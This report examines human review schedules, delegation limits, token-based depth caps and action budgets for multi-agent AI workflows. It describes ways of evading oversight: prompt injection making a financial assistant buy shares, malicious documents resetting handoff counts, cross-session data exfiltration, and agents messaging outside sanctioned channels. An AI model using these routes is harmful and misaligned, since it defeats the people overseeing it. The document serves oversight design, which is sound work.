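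LivePlan also solved more tasks than the monitor that gave advice every five steps, with all three agents. With DeepSeek-V3, for example, LivePlan solved 34.1% of tasks, compared with 28.8% for the fixed schedule and 21.8% without a monitor. Of the tasks DeepSeek-V3 had solved without a monitor, it failed 2 under LivePlan and 16 under the fixed schedule. In one fixed-schedule run, the agent had just found the faulty code when advice arrived at step 10. The advice was to keep looking, based on the mistaken conclusion that the agent had not found the code yet. By the next advice, at step 15, the agent was about to give up.

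*Cadence* found the opposite with one of its two coding agents, which solved 26.7% of the tasks with LivePlan and 34.0% with advice every five steps. The other agent did better with LivePlan, solving 35.3% compared with 30.7%. This second agent uses eleven tools with clearly defined functions, which makes its behaviour easy to match to rules, while the first writes free-form commands. Each team's own monitor did best in that team's tests, so neither study settles which method is better. But the difference between the two agents suggests that rules suit a payment agent with a dedicated payment tool better than one that clicks through a bank's website.

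False alarms become a problem when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a trigger flags 90% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would flag 90 dangerous and 999 harmless ones, or about eleven false alarms for each real one. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to approve everything.

Targeted review can still be better than checking everything. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more covert misbehaviour than blanket oversight, when both approaches wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases. The agents in that experiment had hidden harmful goals, and Jarmak warns against assuming the same gain in ordinary work.

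### A rule that every delegation must shrink the task

A depth limit is also a fixed count, and *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) proposes replacing it with a condition on the work itself. The condition is meant to stop sub-agents from passing a whole task down a chain without any of them doing the work. In the paper's software, a sub-agent that wants to start another must state which part of its task it is handing over and which part it will keep. If it can't name a part to keep, the software rejects the request and instructs it to do the work itself.

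Suppose the legal checker's sub-agent has to compare the liability clause with company policy. It could ask another sub-agent to find the policy and then do the comparison itself, but it could not hand over both tasks. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that each level therefore has less to do than the one above, so delegation must eventually end and the software needs no maximum depth. Unlike a limit of 3, the rule would not block a useful fourth level.

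Requiring a task to shrink at every level guarantees that the handoffs will end only if the task shrinks by some minimum amount each time. A list of ten contract clauses can lose a whole clause at most ten times, but a task described in ordinary language has no such unit. The model also describes both the work it keeps and the work it hands over, so a sub-agent at every level could keep "checking the result" and hand over everything else.

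The rule does not apply to the first agent, to sub-agents that can only read and cannot start others, or to tasks that an agent splits into parallel parts. The software also has a tool that starts one sub-agent for each item in a list, and those sub-agents can use the tool too. Ehrlich and Blackman say they have not seen this lead to endless delegation, probably because each level works on smaller items.

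Even if delegation always ends, it may end after 50 expensive levels, and the answer may be wrong. The rule also doesn't stop a single agent from repeating its own actions forever, and it doesn't involve a person. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but they tested how well the system analyses long texts and did not compare delegation with and without the rule. The two descriptions may help human reviewers more than the guarantee does, because they record what each sub-agent was supposed to do.

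### Reviewing the plan before work starts

GitLab, which sells software for development teams, recommends moving the most important human review to the plan. By the time an agent has written code, it has settled the approach, scope and assumptions, and a reviewer who sees only the result rarely reverses a bad plan. GitLab wants a person to approve the approach, success criteria and difficult cases in advance. A lighter review afterwards checks that the agent followed the plan.

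GitLab offers no measurements, but other evidence partly supports the advice. Wang and colleagues traced 56 of 95 failed runs to the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. Reviewing the plan also gives the later reviewer specific details to check the result against, such as a maximum price and the account that finance has confirmed.

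But a wrong correction to the plan can make an agent perform worse. Liu and colleagues tested a method called SAGE, in which a stronger model reads a finished run, without knowing whether it succeeded, and writes a new plan for a second attempt. The new plans lowered the success rate of two of the three agents and raised that of the third. One plan sent the agent to a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and then failed a task it had previously solved. A manager who knows the company's policy may write better corrections than SAGE did, but agents may follow a manager's mistakes just as closely.

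Agents also differ in how well they keep to a plan. In the same LivePlan study, DeepSeek-V3 skipped a required phase in 81% of runs, compared with 2% for MiniMax-M2.5. A company that uses an agent like DeepSeek-V3 can't assume it will follow an approved plan. Some facts also emerge only during the work. A plan that a manager approved on Monday could not mention the new bank account that the legal checker found on Tuesday.

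### Triggers with a maximum interval

A combined design holds a review when a trigger fires or when the work reaches a maximum interval, whichever comes first. For the vendor contract, the company could require a review:

- before any payment, regardless of the count;
- when the price differs from the vendor's offer, or the bank account is new;
- after three handoffs in sequence without a review;
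- for one completed contract in 20, chosen at random.

For an ordinary contract, a person would review the work at the third handoff, just before the approving agent starts, and again before the payment. If the legal checker found a new bank account at step 9, a person would review it immediately and the count would restart. The third handoff after that would be to the payment agent, so one review could serve as both the third-handoff review and the payment review, if the payment details were ready.

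The triggers also affect how long the maximum interval should be. If triggers caught three quarters of the errors immediately, the scheduled reviews would have to find only the remaining quarter, and the best interval in the earlier calculation would double from about 7 steps to about 14. A company that doubled its interval without testing whether its triggers worked this well would be reviewing half as often with no evidence that the triggers made up for it.

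The closest real example comes from Meta, where Nanda and colleagues had a model inspect coding agents at a fixed interval and give advice only when it found a problem. In a 15-day trial, half of the traffic used the system. Compared with the other half, it had significantly fewer failed tool calls, less text processed and fewer interventions by engineers. Engineers may have intervened less because fewer things went wrong or because they paid less attention.

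Another model classified agents as having recovered in 91% of runs with a single piece of advice. "Recovered" meant the agent stopped the particular misbehaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps, which doesn't show that it finished the task correctly. The inspections also ran while the agent kept working. That may be acceptable for code that an engineer can still change, but a payment could leave the bank before the inspection was complete.

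The adaptive monitor in *Cadence* also had a maximum interval, but only 1.7% of inspections reached it, so the study barely tested whether a maximum helps. Zhou and colleagues' user experiment tested scheduled reviews by people, without risk triggers. None of these studies used human reviewers to compare triggers alone, a maximum interval alone, and both together.

The random sample would slowly give the company some evidence of its own. With 1,000 contracts a month, sampling one in 20 means reviewing 50. If 2% of contracts contained an error that the other reviews had missed, the sample would include about one such contract a month, and the reviewer would still have to notice the error.

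## Who should set the limit, and can it be enforced?

A company can enforce a handoff limit within its own systems if software outside the agents keeps the count. The limit becomes much weaker when work passes to another company, and developers can often avoid it by reorganising the same work into fewer recorded handoffs. One theoretical result suggests that developers will use too many handoffs if other people bear part of the cost. This result supports making developers pay more of that cost, but a regulator can't derive a specific limit from it.

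### Why developers might use too many handoffs

A handoff can burden people other than the developer who added it. If the negotiating agent misreads the legal checker's note, the vendor may spend days on the wrong terms, and an auditor may have to search five agents' records to find out why. In *The Price of Over-Delegation*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Hoshino models how developers behave when they bear only part of this burden.

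The model is a game in which a regulator first sets the share of handoff costs for which developers are liable. Developers then choose where to divide a workflow of consecutive tasks, and each division adds a handoff. Hoshino proves that whenever the share is below 100%, developers divide the work more finely than is best for society.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the first handoff in a workflow saves the developer $10 because a specialist does part of the work better, and the next four save $7, $5, $3 and $1.50. Each handoff costs $4, including the costs to other people.

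| Share of the cost the developer bears | Cost to the developer per handoff | Handoffs the developer chooses | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4 | 3 | $10.00 |
| 50% | $2 | 4 | $9.00 |
| 25% | $1 | 5 | $6.50 |

Full liability would be ideal if enforcing it were free. Because enforcement costs money, Hoshino's best share of liability is the one at which a small increase would cost as much to enforce as it would gain. The remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost. The same pattern appears in a simple version where developers bear a share γ of liability and the loss from extra handoffs is about A(1 − γ)²/2, where A is a constant. If enforcing that share costs e·γ, the best γ is 1 − e/A and the remaining loss is e²/(2A). Halving e would therefore cut the remaining loss to a quarter.

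This theorem comes from a model, not from data on what developers do. It assumes that handoffs harm other people on balance. But a handoff to an agent that checks the work may protect the vendor or the auditor, and a developer who ignored that benefit would use too few such handoffs. The theorem also matters less for a company that runs agents on its own contracts, since the company loses most of the money if it overpays.

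### A cap, liability or both?

The theorem supports liability more directly than it supports a cap. In the example, a cap of three handoffs would work as well as full liability, but the regulator would need to know that workflow's costs and savings to set it. If each handoff cost $6 instead of $4, the best number would be two, and the cap would allow one too many. A developer who paid the full cost would switch to two without being told.

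A cap also counts all handoffs equally. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between handoffs to a sub-agent whose capabilities are fully known, to another agent that the delegating agent already trusts, and to an agent it has never worked with. A handoff to an unfamiliar agent is probably riskier than several to familiar sub-agents, but it counts as only one toward the cap.

Relying on liability is also difficult because someone has to establish who caused the loss. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a person or company that carelessly chooses an AI agent may be liable for negligent selection. When that agent chooses further agents, a claim of negligent supervision becomes more likely. A company that let its agents recruit others without any limit or record would probably find it harder to defend against such a claim.

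*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) describes one way to divide a loss among several parties who pass a problem along. Each party owes the difference between the actual loss from its position onwards and the smallest loss still possible from there. If a contractor could have limited a loss to $10,000 but passed the problem to a provider that let it grow to $14,000, the contractor would owe the extra $4,000. In the model, everyone knows the possible losses in advance, but a court would have to estimate what would have happened if the contractor had chosen differently.

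Good records would make it easier to assign liability. Srinivasan (2026) says an analysis of liability would need traces of agents' actions, tool calls and decisions, and points to the OpenTelemetry project's shared conventions for recording them. But Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Liability also takes effect only after the harm, when the responsible company may be unable to pay.

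There is therefore a case for using both liability and limits, but not for a single legal maximum on handoffs. The company that runs the workflow can best choose a review interval, because it can measure its agents' error rates and its reviewers' detection rates. A regulator could require the company to keep records, hold it liable for losses to others, and set firm limits on actions whose damage nobody could repair or pay for.

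### Where the count is kept

To enforce a limit, software has to count each handoff, pass the count on with the task, and refuse to continue once the count reaches the maximum. How well this works depends on where the count is stored.

The agent's own instructions are the weakest place to set the limit. An agent told to "stop after five handoffs" may miscount, leave the count out of its summary for the next agent, or obey a malicious document that tells it to restart the count. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that an approval rule in a prompt is not equivalent to one that separate software enforces, because the model can ignore the prompt.

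If the harness keeps the count, the agent can't rewrite it. But the count may disappear when the run ends, and another program that takes over the task may start a new one. A gateway that all tool calls must pass through can keep one count for all of a company's agents. The person who configures the gateway can still raise or reset the limit, so the company needs a log of those changes.

The count can also travel with the task in an access token, a signed credential that an agent shows to a service to prove what it may do. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving software access to accounts, uses these tokens. An authorization server issues the token, and a service such as a payment system checks it before acting. An agent can read the count but can't change it without invalidating the signature.

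### Maximum depths in access tokens

Several 2026 proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would put a maximum delegation depth into these tokens. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months and may change or disappear.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, propose giving each agent's token a depth number that must fall with every handoff. If the first agent's token has a depth of 3, that agent can sign a narrower token, with a depth of at most 2, for a second agent. The second can then sign one with a depth of at most 1 for a third. An agent whose token has a depth of 0 can still act but cannot delegate. The service receives the whole chain of tokens and rejects it if the depth fails to fall at any handoff. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation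 Chains*, likewise lets agents create narrower tokens without contacting a server, within the depth and lifetime limits of the earlier token.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the authorization server issue each new token and sign a record of each handoff. The server must refuse a request that would exceed its maximum. In *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), each token contains its position in the chain and a maximum that later tokens cannot raise.

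| Draft | How the token limits depth | Handoffs between agents that a limit of 5 allows |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A number that falls by at least one each time | 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | The number of signed records | 4 or 5 |
| Asor | The token's position and a fixed maximum | 4 |

The results differ because Asor counts the first agent's token towards the maximum, but Li and colleagues do not. In one passage, Liu and colleagues include the user's original grant as a record, but in another they start with the first agent's delegation. Two companies that both set a limit of 5 could therefore disagree about whether the same chain was valid.

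Liu and colleagues recommend a default maximum of 5, and Asor gives 5 as an example of a low setting. Neither cites evidence about errors. Liu and colleagues want to prevent unbounded chains, simplify checking and keep tokens small. Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five records can add as much as 5 kilobytes, and many web servers accept only 8 kilobytes of headers, the part of a request that carries the token. The draft also allows a token to contain only a link to a stored chain, which would keep the token from growing with each handoff.

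These limits reject requests but do not bring in a person. Liu and colleagues provide for human approval separately. The authorization server can require the user to approve a delegation before it issues the token, for example when an agent is new, the operation is risky or the work crosses into another organisation. In the draft by Li and colleagues, the user's approval must cover the maximum depth, but the draft does not specify how to explain that depth to the user. A user who approves "delegation depth 5" may not know which agents will eventually receive access.

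Under all these drafts, authority can shrink or stay the same along the chain, but it can't grow. This suits a manager that gives each helper part of its own authority, but not the five-agent contract workflow, where the first agent would need permission to pay the vendor just so the last agent could inherit it. The company could instead give the payment agent its own token when its turn comes. That is safer, but the new token restarts the count of handoffs.

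### Chains that cross companies

Suppose the company's legal checker sends a clause to an outside law firm's agent, which asks a translation company's agent for help. A counter in the company's software records the first handoff but probably not the second. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) addresses this with a chain of permissions that travels across organisations, so the receiving service can check every link.

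The service has to trust every organisation's signature, or rely on one of them to check and re-sign the earlier records. Companies may also not want to share the chain. Liu and colleagues warn that it reveals how their agents work together, which competitors might find useful. If the law firm starts a new chain with its own authorization, the translation company sees only a short, valid chain, so each company can stay below its limit while the task as a whole goes far beyond it.

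Earlier tokens can cause a similar problem. When Niyikiza announced his draft on the OAuth mailing list, one reviewer, Neil, objected that the broader token remains valid after an agent derives a narrower one. An agent that obtained the earlier token might use it to act with more authority and a lower count. Asor acknowledges this weakness and recommends tokens that expire quickly and work only with the holder's private key.

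Kolhe (2026), in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, reports that no major identity provider natively supports two of the token formats designed for this kind of narrowing, though companies can apply similar principles with OAuth. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software and has an interest in the problem. In a demonstration he describes, a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news, and hidden instructions in the reply led the assistant to buy ten shares without the user's knowledge. The attack needed only one delegation, so a limit of five would not have stopped it.

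### Budgets that shrink along the chain

In Muruaga's *Bounded Agents*, software outside the model creates a signed record of the permitted resources and actions when a person starts a task. At each handoff, the next agent receives only the permissions that both the previous agent's authority and its own role allow. The record also sets budgets for delegation depth, irreversible effects, total potential damage and other quantities, and no agent can increase them.

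Before each action, a gateway checks the agent's identity, permissions and remaining budgets, and the session's earlier actions. It can therefore allow an agent to read a confidential file or send an external email, but not both. An action with a high impact score needs a single-use approval for that exact action. The system refuses any action it cannot log.

The budget for potential damage creates a different handoff limit for each kind of action. Muruaga gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1 and suggests multiplying the ceiling by 0.7 at every handoff. If the first agent starts with a ceiling of 1 and has used none of it, the ceiling is 0.7 after one handoff, 0.49 after two and 0.34 after three. With Muruaga's sample scores, an agent could still use a shared team document (0.40) after two handoffs but not after three. It could not send an external email (0.78) after even one.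 Muruaga offers 0.7 as a cautious default and did not estimate it from data.

Muruaga tested the software on 99 delegation chains with two to eight handoffs. It allowed all 23 valid cases and refused all 76 invalid ones. These tests show that the software applies its rules, but not that a chain of two handoffs produces better work than a chain of eight.

A harder test simulated an agent under an attacker's control by inserting a harmful tool call after its first legitimate one. Protection cut the success rate of attacks that tried to send data or money to an outsider from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attempts to delete things and from 90.5% to 12.1% for other manipulation. On a separate benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one harmful action still succeeded, because the agent had permission for that type of action. In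 the contract workflow, a permitted payment at the wrong price could get through in the same way.

The protection made agents less useful. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task in about 84% of 949 test cases. The rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when it simulated human approval. In the banking tasks, which were the closest to the vendor contract, the rate fell by 10 points with simulated approval. Real approvals would have greater drawbacks, because human approvers get tired and take time to respond. All the benchmarks were synthetic, and Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks himself. As he expected, one attack succeeded by reading the data in one session and sending it in another, because the system starts a new history for each session.

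### Same work, fewer recorded handoffs

A company can evade its own limit without meaning to. The table shows four ways to organise the vendor contract and what a counter of total handoffs would record for each. The company's limit is 5, and the counter includes only handoffs that the software labels as handoffs.

| Arrangement | Recorded handoffs | Does the limit stop the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in sequence, with two sub-agents | 6 | Yes, before the payment agent starts |
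| A manager that calls the specialists as tools | 0 | No |
| One agent that plays every role | 0 | No |
| Five agents, with a new session before the approver starts | 4, then 1 | No |

The company could fix the second arrangement by counting every call that starts another model with its own instructions, whatever the developer calls it. Merging the roles is harder to address because no handoffs remain. The merged agent still takes about 30 steps and can still misread the price, but no second agent reads the contract afresh, and one agent has both the negotiating and the payment tools. A strict cap on handoffs could therefore encourage developers to remove useful checks. Adding a limit on steps would reduce that incentive.

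Work can also continue while approval is pending. Suppose the software pauses the contract at the third handoff, but a sub-agent that started earlier is still running and emails the vendor. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from a gate that prevents the action. Pausing one agent may not be enough, because an agent that has been replaced may keep working unless it is told to stop. Jarmak proposes that the target system check whether the agent still has authority, so in this example the email server would reject the message. The software should also tie each approval to exact details, as Muruaga does, so that permission to pay $5,000 does not cover a payment that rises to $50,000 while the request is waiting.

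Agents may also communicate without a recorded handoff. METR reported in August 2026 that agents involved in that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exchanged messages outside sanctioned channels. A count of sanctioned handoffs would not include those messages.

### Counting outside effects

One way to address these weaknesses is to count actions that affect the outside world, such as emails, payments and deletions. For the vendor contract, the company could allow two emails to the vendor before a person reviews the work, and no payment without approval. Calling the specialists as tools or merging them into one agent would not change this count, because the same emails would still go through the email server. Unrecorded messages between agents would not change it either, as long as the agents had no other route to the outside.

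*Bounded Agents* already includes such a budget. In one test, an agent with a budget of two transfers attempted three, and the gateway blocked the third. The company could attach the budget to the bank account instead of the agent's session, so that starting a new session would not reset it. The bank would then count every payment from that account, whichever agent or company requested it.

A count of effects can still be a poor measure of harm, since a $50,000 payment counts the same as a $50 payment. The company would also need a limit on the total amount paid. It would have to decide what counts as an outside effect, too. If the reading agent saves a wrong price in a database, nothing leaves the company, but every later contract that uses the database may repeat the error. For agents that can run any command, the company also has to control network connections.

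A count of effects, like a trigger on irreversible actions, does nothing about a misread price until an agent acts on the outside world. The company therefore still needs a maximum number of steps between reviews.
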